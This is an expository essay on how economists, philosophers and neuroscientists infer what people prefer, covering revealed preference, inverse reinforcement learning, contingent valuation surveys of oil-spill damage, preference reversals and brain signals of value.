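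The best recent defence of revealed preference, Thoma's (2020) *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes part of the mentalists' case. Suppose Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. If we looked only at where they went, we would attribute the same preference to both. Thoma argues that we should use beliefs to describe the options. Tony didn't think Vesuvio was an option, so he didn't choose against it. Thoma calls this a "limited mentalism" and argues that we can still understand the preferences themselves as actual or hypothetical choices.

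Hausman replies that we work out what people believe partly by assuming what they want, so attributing beliefs to them already requires assumptions about their mental preferences. He also thinks that a disposition to choose something if one believed it to be available is already a state of mind. Thoma could answer that economists don't need their own theory of how we find out what people believe. That may be enough for predicting how many pizzas a restaurant will sell. But we still can't avoid assumptions about people's minds, because we have to know what Tony thought before we can say what he was choosing between.

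Another worry is that revealed preferences explain nothing. If "she prefers tea" just means that she chooses tea, her preference can hardly explain her choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that we can explain things by unifying them. On this view, a single ranking that fits hundreds of purchases explains something about each of them, even if it didn't cause them.

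### Welfare from choices alone

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel wanted to judge people's welfare without settling any of this. In *Beyond revealed preference* (2009), they propose that x is better for a person than y if she never chooses y when x is also available. They count her choices under every *frame*, meaning any feature of the situation that can affect her choice but we think is irrelevant to how good the options are for her.

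Suppose an employer offers a pension plan, and a woman stays in it if she is enrolled automatically but doesn't join if she has to sign up. Since her choice between the plan and her full salary depends on the default, the criterion leaves the two unranked. But suppose there is also a version of the plan with higher fees and no extra benefits, and she never picks it when the cheaper version is on offer. The cheaper version is then better for her, whatever the default.

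The criterion gives an ordering without circles, provided that we know what an agent would choose from every set of options. Suppose Maurice's three choices were inconsistent however we described them, and we offered him all three holidays at once. If he picks Rome, he has chosen it when home was available, so home no longer ranks above Rome. Rome still ranks above mountaineering, and mountaineering above home, but Rome and home are now unranked. This removes the circle, but the ranking still isn't transitive, so it doesn't give us a utility function.

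Someone still has to decide what counts as a frame. If being enrolled automatically reassures the woman that the plan is sound, the default may matter to her for a good reason. Ron raises a further problem. If he picks B before reading the leaflet and A afterwards, the medicines are unranked unless we throw out his uninformed choice. Bernheim and Rangel allow us to discard choices when other evidence shows that the person misunderstood her options. This is sensible, but it means that the criterion no longer uses choices alone. (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the wider practice of treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences behind them.)

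### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we couldn't avoid these judgements even if we knew everything a person would ever do. They work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer is programmed to infer what someone wants from how they behave, but their argument applies to any observer.

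One model describes a person by a goal and a decision procedure. The goal, R, gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The decision procedure, p, turns goals into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is what the person would do in every situation, a goal and a procedure fit the person when p(R) = π.

*Any* goal fits any behaviour. We just pair the goal with a procedure that ignores it and produces π regardless. This sounds like cheating, but it shows that behaviour can't rule out a single goal until we assume something about how people decide. Here are five explanations of everything Ron does, including his choice of medicine:

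| How he decides | What he wants |
|---|---|
| He follows a fixed script | Nothing |
| He always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what he does |
| He always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid doing what he does |
| He pursues his goals sensibly, given his beliefs | To recover, and so on |
| He does whatever he thinks will defeat his goals | To stay ill, and so on |

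The last explanation reverses both parts of the fourth, and the two reversals cancel out.

Most of these explanations are silly, but we can't rule them out by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits Ron lets us work out his behaviour by applying the procedure to the goal, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for his behaviour. We can write the first three by adding a few lines to that program, which makes them about as short as possible. The fifth needs only two more minus signs than the fourth, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether Ron wants to recover or to stay ill.

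They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the first three because it has to distinguish Ron's mistakes from his aims. In one experiment, for example, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include how much of each price was due to this bias, and why the bias was stronger for chocolate than for wine. This step is less certain, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even if the sensible explanation were as short as the silly ones, its length would be no reason to prefer it.

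The length of a program depends on the programming language, and we could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and limit their result to languages in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. The possibility of such a language doesn't seem to me to weaken their result much, because we would already have to know which explanation was sensible to design it.

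### Assumptions that help

People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*. Revealed preference theory makes a very strong one, that people choose the best option they can afford.

A common weaker assumption is that people choose better options more often. If a woman picks coffee 73 per cent of the time and tea 27 per cent, the standard formula gives

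value of coffee − value of tea = log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a person's choices aren't enough to determine her rewards, beliefs and patience all at once. Suppose we already know her beliefs and patience, and we observe how often she chooses each of three options in ten situations. The frequencies in each situation add up to 1, so we learn only two independent numbers per situation, or 20 in total, but we need to find 30 rewards. We therefore have to make one more assumption for each situation, such as that the reward for a particular option is zero.

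We can also start with a task where the goal is obvious. If a player serving in a match wants only to win the game, we can infer from her choices what she believes about her chances. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes similar work in which researchers estimated drivers' skill by assuming that they didn't want to hit obstacles. Once we've learned how someone makes decisions, we could use that to interpret her behaviour elsewhere. This works only if she makes the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, and someone who drives well may still choose a pension badly.

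If we wrongly assume that Jack the smoker makes only random mistakes, we will count each cigarette as further evidence that he prefers smoking to health. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before we draw false conclusions about her goals, and how much stays ambiguous when the model is right. A related paper, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), covers people who are especially impatient about the near future. They might take €50 today over €60 next week, yet prefer €60 in 53 weeks to €50 in 52. These results make the problem more precise, but someone still has to choose the model.

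Another approach is to look at how a person reaches her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one possible hand would beat her, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If we could see that she was calculating the odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first need to know which part of her thinking was about the cards and which was about Bob, and the human brain doesn't come with those labels.

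### Finding preferences in a physical system

In all these cases, we at least know who is choosing. Oesterheld (2018) tries to do without this knowledge in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*. His model world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells whose states change by fixed rules. The rules don't specify which patterns of cells are agents or what those agents want.

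Oesterheld asks what goal someone would probably have had if they had *chosen* to put a given pattern there. For a pattern s and a possible utility function u, Bayes' theorem gives

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

Here P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise u would choose s, and P(u) is higher for simpler goals. Suppose we find a thermostat and consider only two goals, which we initially think equally likely: keeping the room at 20 degrees and making it as hot as possible. If a designer with the first goal would choose this device one time in 100, and a designer with the second one time in 10,000, the probability of the first goal is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0001), or about 99 per cent. The method also discounts goals that almost anything would serve. Nearly every object increases disorder, so a designer who wanted disorder would have little reason to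 pick a thermostat in particular.

The pattern's welfare is then the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by these probabilities:

U(s) = Σ P(u | s) × u(h),

where h is the whole history of the world. Oesterheld applies this to every pattern at every moment, and relies on meaningless patterns getting utility functions that are indifferent to everything.

He admits that nobody could compute this, and that trivial patterns with trivial preferences might dominate the total. He also needs a theory of rational choice to say what the designer would do. This theory is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it is useful because a designer who tries to achieve her goals won't build something that defeats them.

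But it isn't clear what the designer should know. If she knows which medicine works and wants Ron to get well, she would be unlikely to choose a Ron who reaches for B, so his choice counts as evidence that he wants to stay ill. If she shares his mistaken belief that B works, the same choice is evidence that he wants to recover. To get the right answer about Ron, we would still have to decide which of his beliefs to give her.

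## What people say they want

The easiest way to find out whether Ron wants to get well is to ask him. His answer is behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains, and we have to assume that he understands the question and is trying to tell the truth. But that is often a safe assumption, and he can tell us things we can't infer from his choice of pill, such as that he thinks B is the better medicine.

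People sometimes care about things that none of their choices reveal. Suppose an oil spill kills thousands of seabirds on a coast that a woman in Ohio will never visit. She may be sorry that they died and might have paid to prevent it, but nothing she buys will show this. Economists call what she has lost *existence value* or *passive-use value*. In 1989 an American court ruled that governments could claim for such losses from polluters if they could measure them reliably. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) advised the US government on whether surveys could measure these losses reliably, and they knew of no other method that could.

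### From a vote to a value

In a *contingent valuation* survey, researchers describe a change and ask whether people would pay for it. Early surveys often asked for the most a person would pay. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) describes a now-common format, a single yes-or-no question that economists treat as a vote in an imaginary referendum.

The largest survey of this kind followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when a BP oil well leaked 134 million gallons into the Gulf of Mexico. Kiderra (2017), in *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion*, describes how it worked. Interviewers visited 3,656 randomly selected adults and explained what the spill had done. They then described a way to prevent another one, which was to drill a relief well alongside each new well, so that engineers could stop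 a leak in days instead of months. Each person voted for or against this programme at one of five prices, chosen at random, which their household would pay as a one-off tax. Among those who heard the fuller description of the damage, the votes were:

| Tax | $15 | $65 | $135 | $265 | $435 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted for | 57.7% | 48.8% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 28.1% |

Nobody had to state a maximum, but someone who votes yes at $65 is apparently willing to pay at least $65. Since chance decided who saw which price, we can treat the five groups as samples of the same public. About 58 per cent would pay the first $15, about 49 per cent would pay the next $50 as well, and so on. If we assume that nobody would pay a cent more than the votes imply, the average is

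0.577 × 15 + 0.488 × 50 + 0.380 × 70 + 0.346 × 130 + 0.281 × 170 ≈ $152.

The researchers' own figure was $153. They multiplied it by about 113 million households to get $17.2 billion.

This is a cautious estimate if people voted honestly. A voter who thinks that her vote might count, and that she would really have to pay, has no reason to vote for a programme that costs more than it is worth to her. When researchers instead ask for the most she would pay, she can name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it.

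### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known evidence against these surveys came from research that Exxon funded after an earlier spill, from the tanker Exxon Valdez in 1989. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) report it in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. They gave people at two shopping malls near Atlanta a questionnaire about migrating waterfowl that die when they land in ponds of waste oil. Covering the ponds with wire nets would save the birds but raise prices. The questionnaire's three versions differed only in how many birds the nets would save each year.

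| Birds saved | Average payment | Median payment | Answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 281 |

The differences were not statistically significant. Economists call this *insensitivity to scope*. We might expect people to care less about each extra bird, but these answers imply that the first 2,000 birds are worth $80 and the next 198,000 almost nothing. Arrow and colleagues thought it hard to see how consistent preferences could produce that result.

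The economist Richard Carson, who worked for the State of Alaska on the Exxon Valdez damage and later on the Deepwater Horizon survey, replies in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) that the questionnaires also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, which may have made them all sound small. A few very large answers can also hide a pattern. Schkade and Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and found no clear trend, but when Carson removed the two largest answers, the averages rose with the number of birds, from $54 to $62 to $88.

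Carson concedes that the original bird study is probably evidence of insensitivity, if a quick survey in a shopping mall can be relied on. His main claim is that careful researchers can usually avoid the problem, and he cites more than thirty other relevant tests. The Deepwater Horizon survey supports his claim. Some participants heard only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, while others also heard about dolphins, corals, young fish and turtles. At every price, more people supported preventing the longer list of harms, and average willingness to pay rose from $136 to $153.

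So people can respond to scope, but it is less clear that they respond enough. An extra $17 may be all that the dolphins, corals and turtles are worth to the average household once the marshes are safe. Or people may have been voting on oil spills in general, with a small adjustment for the details. Carson says that economic theory predicts only that people will pay more for more, not how much more. If so, a survey can pass a scope test even if its dollar figures are badly wrong.

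### Paying for a good feeling

In a telephone survey, Kahneman and Knetsch (1992, *Valuing public goods*) asked one group how much they would pay for environmental services in general, then how much of that sum should go to disaster preparedness, and then how much of that portion should go to rescue equipment and personnel. A second group started with disaster preparedness, and a third was asked only about rescue equipment and personnel.

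| Average payment | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | – | – |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | – |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People asked only about rescue equipment offered to pay almost nine times as much for it as people asked about it last in a series of causes. Each group offered a similar amount for whatever it was asked about first. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were buying moral satisfaction, and that the size of the cause made little difference to how much satisfaction they got.

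Carson answers that we should expect the order to matter. Someone who has just paid for one public good has less money left and may have less need of another. The first effect must be small, because $136 wouldn't make most households much poorer, but the second could be large. He adds that the first group had little reason to think "environmental services" included disaster preparedness.

He also argues that it doesn't matter *why* people would pay, as long as they really would. This is in the spirit of decision theory, which assigns utilities without regard to motives. But a court needs to know what people have lost. Arrow and colleagues point out that if a payment includes the pleasure of doing something praiseworthy, it may be larger than the compensation people are owed. When a spill kills the birds, the woman in Ohio loses the birds but not the satisfaction of having helped to save them,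 because nobody had asked her to help. So her motive affects what we can use the amount she would pay for, even if it doesn't affect how she would vote.

The way people pay may change their motive. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, a 1994 psychology study, found that a model of altruism could explain what people said they would pay for environmental quality, except when the payment was a tax. Carson similarly observes that the economic theory of the "warm glow" was about donations, and that anonymous taxpayers may not feel that glow.

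Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, offer a broader explanation. They think that people who answer in dollars are expressing an attitude, much as they would on a scale from one to seven, and that jurors do the same when they set punitive damages. This would explain why dollar answers closely track other ratings of how good or bad something is, and why people who feel equally strongly name very different sums. It also fits the answers about the birds, because the thought of a bird soaked in oil is equally upsetting whether there are 2,000 of them or 200,000.

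### Would they really pay?

In one experiment that Arrow and colleagues describe, researchers asked some people whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two Montana rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked others to give it on the spot. More people agreed when the gift was hypothetical, though those who agreed offered similar amounts in both groups.

Economists call the gap between stated and real payments *hypothetical bias*. In a foreword to the second edition of the bird study, Kevin Boyle cites a review of 28 studies in which the median overstatement was 35 per cent. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) combined 77 studies and found an average overstatement of 21 per cent. It also found that asking people directly what they would pay was more accurate than asking indirect questions, contrary to what most marketing researchers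 assumed. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018) reviewed 131 studies. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, it found that the gap shrank by 95 per cent when researchers stressed that honest answers mattered.

These results are encouraging for Carson's side, since we can correct for an exaggeration if we know its size. But researchers can measure it only where they can also collect real money, and nobody can check the answer of the woman in Ohio by selling her the survival of a species. The size of the exaggeration may also depend on what is for sale. *Self-image and valuation of moral goods* attributes much of this variation to people's wish to think well of themselves, which should matter more for rare fish than for strawberries.

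Arrow and colleagues concluded that, under strict conditions, contingent valuation could be reliable enough to be the "starting point" for a court's assessment of damages. They wanted in-person interviews, a yes-or-no vote, and reminders of what else people could do with the money. They would also reject any survey whose answers did not vary adequately with scope. But the OECD reports that in 2012 the economist Jerry Hausman (not the Hausman of the previous section) still called the method "hopeless".

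The amount people say they would pay can depend on how they are asked. In an experiment on preventing oil spills, Desvousges and colleagues asked some people to name the most they would pay, and only 3 per cent named $1,000 or more. Of those asked instead whether they would pay a fixed price of $1,000, 34 per cent said yes. Perhaps they took the price as a hint about what was reasonable, or said yes to show support. We can't tell from these answers alone which percentage is closer to the truth.

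### The safe bet and the long shot

Psychologists had already found something similar with gambles. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments using pairs of bets like this one:

- *Safe bet*: a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, otherwise lose $1.
- *Long shot*: an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, otherwise lose $1.50.

On average the bets pay almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the safe bet but, when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, name a higher price for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher in *every* pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

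Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. She then seems to prefer the safe bet to the long shot, to regard the long shot as equal to $6, to prefer $6 to $4, and to regard $4 as equal to the safe bet. This is a circle like Maurice's, but harder to excuse, because Maurice minded looking like a coward, whereas she presumably doesn't care whether she gets a bet by choosing it or by declining to sell it.

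The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' experiments were at fault. In 1979 they repeated them with real money and other safeguards, and the reversals persisted.

The usual explanation is that the question affects what people focus on. Someone naming a sum of money starts from the $16 prize and doesn't come down far enough, while someone choosing between the bets focuses more on the chance of winning. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman supported this in 1990 by also asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. They found that most reversals came from overpricing the long shot, and few from intransitive choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

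Slovic and others infer that we often have no existing preference to report, and construct one when asked. I think this is true of some preferences, but the bets don't show that it is true of all of them. The two bets are nearly equal in value, so a small influence is enough to change the answer. Nobody needs to construct a preference for winning $16 over winning $4. Experience also helps. James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that reversals faded when people traded bets repeatedly in a market. Contingent valuation can rarely rely on such experience, because hardly anyone has bought goods like clean coastlines.

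### Refusing to name a price

In the bird survey, 95 of the 1,205 participants answered $0 for reasons such as believing their household shouldn't have to pay. Desvousges and colleagues classed these answers as protests and excluded them, along with 206 that contained no number, so a quarter of the participants gave no usable price.

Some of them were probably unsure. Others may have had what the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca call a *protected value*, one that a person refuses to trade for anything else, especially money. It is hard to know how to record such a person's answer. If we record $0, we treat her as though she didn't care about the birds. If we record an infinite amount, she outweighs everybody else. If we leave her out, we may exclude the people who care most.

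A protected value also violates continuity if the person would refuse even the tiniest risk to the thing she protects. Few people seem to be that strict. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that many people who called a value absolute would compromise on it when the harm was small or unlikely enough.

Someone who refuses to name a price may be objecting to being asked to bargain at all. Philip Tetlock and colleagues told people about a hospital administrator who had to choose between spending a million dollars to save a boy's life and spending it on the hospital's other needs. Even when the administrator saved the boy, people thought worse of him if he had agonised over the decision first. If refusing to consider a price is part of how we show that something matters to us, we can't treat the refusal as a very high price.

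### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks surveys like these rest on a mistake about what people are telling us. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he recalls asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wilderness valley in California. Few of them wanted to visit the valley as it was, and many more would have gone there to ski. Yet almost all thought building the resort would be wrong.

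Sagoff concludes that the students had preferences both as *consumers*, who want things for themselves, and as *citizens*, who have views about what their country should do. A citizen's view is a judgement that can be right or wrong, and she should support it with reasons. When jurors disagree about whether a defendant is guilty, we don't ask how much each would pay for a conviction. Sagoff thinks it is equally confused to measure a student's opposition to the resort by what she would pay to stop it.

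A defender can reply that citizens have to think about costs too. A student who opposes the resort still has to decide whether saving the valley is worth closing a school, and voters in a referendum on a tax face the same kind of question. This is a good reply to the charge that price is irrelevant, but it doesn't justify economists in then averaging the answers as if each voter had said how much the valley was worth *to her*. If people vote as citizens, 48.8 per cent in favour at $65 may mean only that about half the public thinks the tax would be good policy.

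### What would make you happier?

People can also say they would choose one thing while expecting to be happier with another. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues tested this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). They gave nearly 2,700 people hypothetical dilemmas and asked which option they would choose and which would make them happier. One dilemma was between a job paying $80,000 that allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allows six.

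People's stated choices matched their own forecasts of happiness about 83 per cent of the time. The exceptions followed a pattern, so they were not just carelessness. People were more likely to choose against their forecasts for the sake of things like a sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status or their family's happiness. This fits Harsanyi's view that we want many things besides pleasure. But the experiment compares only statements, and people might not take the job they say they would.

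In a study of Twitter published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what users said they wanted with what they did. Twitter's algorithm chose posts largely by predicting what each user would click on, like, share or reply to, so its choices roughly measure revealed preference. The researchers showed users some posts the algorithm had picked for them and some that were the latest from accounts they followed, and asked whether they wanted to see posts like these. Of the political posts, 62 per cent of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the latest posts. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political posts, and said these posts made them feel worse about the other side.

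Clicks and replies are a poor sign of preference, since someone may reply to a post because she hates it. What people say they want may not be a better guide, because they may like to say that they want calm and balanced news whether or not they do. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts by what users said they wanted, users saw fewer angry posts, but they may also have seen more posts they already agreed with.

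### Reasons behind the same vote

Arrow and colleagues recommended that interviewers follow every vote by asking "Why did you vote yes/no?" Suppose two people both vote against a $65 tax to prevent oil spills. One says clean beaches aren't worth $65 to her. The other says they are worth far more, but the oil companies should pay. If we looked only at their votes, we would wrongly conclude that the second person also values clean beaches at less than $65.

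The dollar figures are fragile, but the main advantage of asking seems to be that we can learn from people's reasons what they thought they were choosing between. We needed to know this to interpret Maurice, the dinner guest and Ron. The philosopher David Gauthier goes further and won't rely on a preference unless the person's words and choices agree.

People can be wrong about their reasons, however. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked to explain their choice.

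We can often test a stated reason by changing the case. If we tell the second voter that the oil companies will pay for the programme after all, and she still votes against it, we should doubt her explanation.

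## What brain signals of value show

People can misreport their wishes as well as their reasons, and we can interpret their choices in many ways. Some researchers have therefore looked for a more direct measure of value in the brain. Their field, neuroeconomics, combines economic models of choice with recordings of brain activity. Many of them accept the *common-currency hypothesis*, according to which the brain values every option on a single scale, even options as different as a meal and a film, and we then choose the option with the highest value. If that is right and we could read the scale, we might find out what someone prefers without watching her choose or relying on what she says.

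Nobody knows in advance which brain activity reflects value, so researchers first offer someone choices and use her decisions to estimate how much each option is worth to her. They then look for brain activity that rises and falls with those estimates.

### Monkeys and juice

In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published the best-known experiment of this kind. Monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts while the researchers recorded from 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Hartner (2014), in *From desire to subjective value*, explains how choices like these yield values. Suppose a monkey takes one drop of juice A over three drops of juice B, takes six drops of B over one of A, and is indifferent between one drop of A and four of B. One drop of A is then worth four drops of B to this monkey. With a drop of B as the unit,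 we get:

| Offer | Juice taken | Value of A on offer | Value of B on offer | Value of juice taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | A | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 drop of A or 8 of B | B | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 drops of A or 6 of B | A | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Some cells tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, and others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey took. A cell of the second kind should fire equally in the last two cases, where the monkey drinks eight drops of B or two drops of A. A third group responded only to which juice the monkey took. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that these cells responded the same way whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, and whichever way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it. The cells therefore seem to track the juices and not the monkey's movements.

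The values in the table depend on the assumption that the eighth drop of B is worth as much as the first. The lottery method doesn't need this assumption, so the two methods will give different numbers if it is false. In that case, if a cell's firing rises linearly with the number of drops, it won't rise linearly with utility.

*The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007) reports a later experiment with three juices, in which the cells' response to one juice was largely independent of which other juice was on offer. Fixed values like these can't produce circular preferences like Maurice's. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also describe a study in which people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex made circular choices between foods more often than healthy people did. This suggests the region helps us choose consistently, though the damage was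 usually extensive.

However, the same firing rate can stand for different values. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes how the cells adjust to the range of amounts on offer. Suppose a cell fires 20 times a second for the largest amount available. Ten firings a second then means two drops of juice if offers go up to four drops, but five if they go up to ten. The monkeys' preferences stay the same, so some later process must correct for the change. This counts against the proposal to measure welfare by firing rates, since the same rate doesn't even stand for a fixed amount of juice.

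### Two hundred studies of people

Researchers can seldom put electrodes into human brains, so most studies of people use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen across small blocks of tissue. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants. They counted one outcome as more valuable than another only if there was evidence other than brain activity that people preferred it, such as choices, ratings or a larger sum of money. For example, they left out one study's conclusion that a face's appeal depends partly on where it is looking, because the evidence for that was brain activity.

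Researchers counted how many studies had reported a peak of activity within a centimetre of each point in the brain. Of the 200 studies that found more activity for better outcomes, 42 per cent had a peak near the same spot in the striatum, deep inside the brain, and 23.5 per cent had one near the same spot in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down behind the forehead. This is far more agreement than expected by chance. Still, most studies reported no peak near even the most common spot, perhaps because they were small (half had 17 participants or fewer).

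Some regions seem to respond to how *important* an outcome is, whether it is good or bad. The anterior insula, for example, tends to be more active for large gains and losses than for small ones. In an experiment with no losses, we could easily mistake this activity for a signal of value.

Bartra and colleagues then looked for regions that responded mainly to better outcomes, both when people were deciding and when they received something, and for money as well as for things like juice and music. Two areas met all these criteria, one in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and one in the lower front part of the striatum. The common-currency hypothesis predicts that such areas exist, but finding them doesn't prove it, because an area could respond to both money and juice without putting their values on a common scale. To show that the brain uses one currency, we would need to find that €5 and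 a meal produce the same response in someone who values them equally.

Inferring value from brain activity is also risky. Bartra and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,351 imaging studies, 68 of which involved reward. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, multiplied by nine the odds that a study involved reward. For a study picked at random, those odds are 68 to 1,283, a probability of about 5 per cent. Multiplying the odds by nine raises the probability to about 32 per cent. So the activity is good evidence of reward, but if we know nothing else about the study, reward is still less likely than not.

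### Predicting choices and catching free-riders

In 2014 Alec Smith, Douglas Bernheim, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel tested whether brain activity could predict people's future choices. They scanned people who were just looking at pictures of snacks, and later asked them to choose between the snacks. A statistical model trained on some of these choices could predict others better than chance, including choices about new snacks and choices by new people.

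A method like this could be useful where we have no choices to observe, as with the woman in Ohio and the seabirds. But the model must first learn from other choices. It learned from choices between snacks, and we have no comparable record of people paying to save seabirds. To apply it to seabirds, we would have to assume that the brain values both in the same way, which is the common-currency hypothesis again.

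In 2009, Ian Krajbich, Camerer, John Ledyard and Rangel applied brain scans to the problem of *free-riding*. If neighbours are deciding whether to buy a street lamp, and those who value it more will pay more, each has a reason to understate its value and let the others pay. In a laboratory version of this problem, the researchers used a scanner to guess whether each person placed a high or a low value on the public good, then based people's payments on both the guess and what they reported.

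The scanner doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. Suppose it guesses correctly 60 per cent of the time, and a woman who values the lamp highly can save €4 in tax by lying. We pay her €16 if her report matches the scan and fine her €24 if it doesn't. If she is honest, she can expect

0.6 × €16 − 0.4 × €24 = €0.

If she lies, she can expect

0.4 × €16 − 0.6 × €24 = −€8,

which is more than the €4 she saves. Honesty therefore pays on average, although an honest person will still be €24 poorer two times in five. If she dislikes risk, she may reasonably object to the whole scheme.

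This would be harder outside the laboratory. The researchers told participants how much money the public good would earn them, so they knew the true values and could train their model on them. For a real street lamp, they would first need honest valuations, and getting these was the original problem. They might train the model on things people buy for themselves, but they would have to assume that the same brain activity measures the value of a lamp.

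### Wanting without liking

Even a signal that predicts choices perfectly might not show what people enjoy. When the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues destroyed almost all of the dopamine in rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube-feeding. But they still licked their lips as healthy rats do when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths. In other experiments, a drug that increases dopamine made rats work harder for sugar when they noticed a cue for it, but didn't make them lick their lips more when they got it. Berridge concluded that dopamine drives *wanting*, the pull of a reward or a cue for it, and that *liking*, the pleasure of having the reward, depends on other processes.

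Lip-licking is only indirect evidence of pleasure, since rats can't tell us how sugar tastes. But the distinction between wanting and liking fits many addicts' reports that their craving has grown while their enjoyment has faded. It also fits Pollock's case of the person who longs for a dish that he knows will disappoint him.

Neuroeconomists generally study wanting rather than liking. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* points out that "subjective value" in economics refers to what a person chooses, not to how pleasant it feels. Bartra and colleagues found the same large regions active when people made decisions and when they received rewards, which might suggest that wanting and liking go together. But they add that those regions could contain finer anatomical or chemical differences that fMRI can't detect.

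Anyone who wants to treat one signal as a person's good therefore has to choose between wanting and liking. If we choose wanting, Jack the smoker's strong response to the sight of a cigarette packet counts in favour of his smoking, even if he no longer enjoys it. Choosing liking brings us closer to Pollock's theory and its problems. A perfect measure of liking would presumably count against Freud's refusal of painkillers, and neither signal obviously measures the importance he gave to thinking clearly.

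### Does the brain compute value?

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, doubt that the brain normally calculates value, meaning a single number that makes any two goods comparable. They accept that it may do so occasionally, but argue that we can usually choose without calculating value.

Someone looking for a flat, for instance, could use something like the alphabetical rule and consider size only if the prices are close. She needn't add up scores for price, size and location. Laboratory studies suggest that people often choose this way, comparing all the options on one feature before moving to the next. Rules of this kind can also explain many choices that break the axioms, including those in Allais's puzzle.

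People can also learn *what to do* without learning what anything is worth. Suppose four levers give an animal one, two, three and three drops of juice. It tries them, becomes more likely to repeat whatever turned out better than expected, and may end up always pressing the third lever. Its tendencies to press the four levers could then be 0, 0, 1 and 0. No other policy would get it more juice, but we couldn't tell from these numbers that the fourth lever is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

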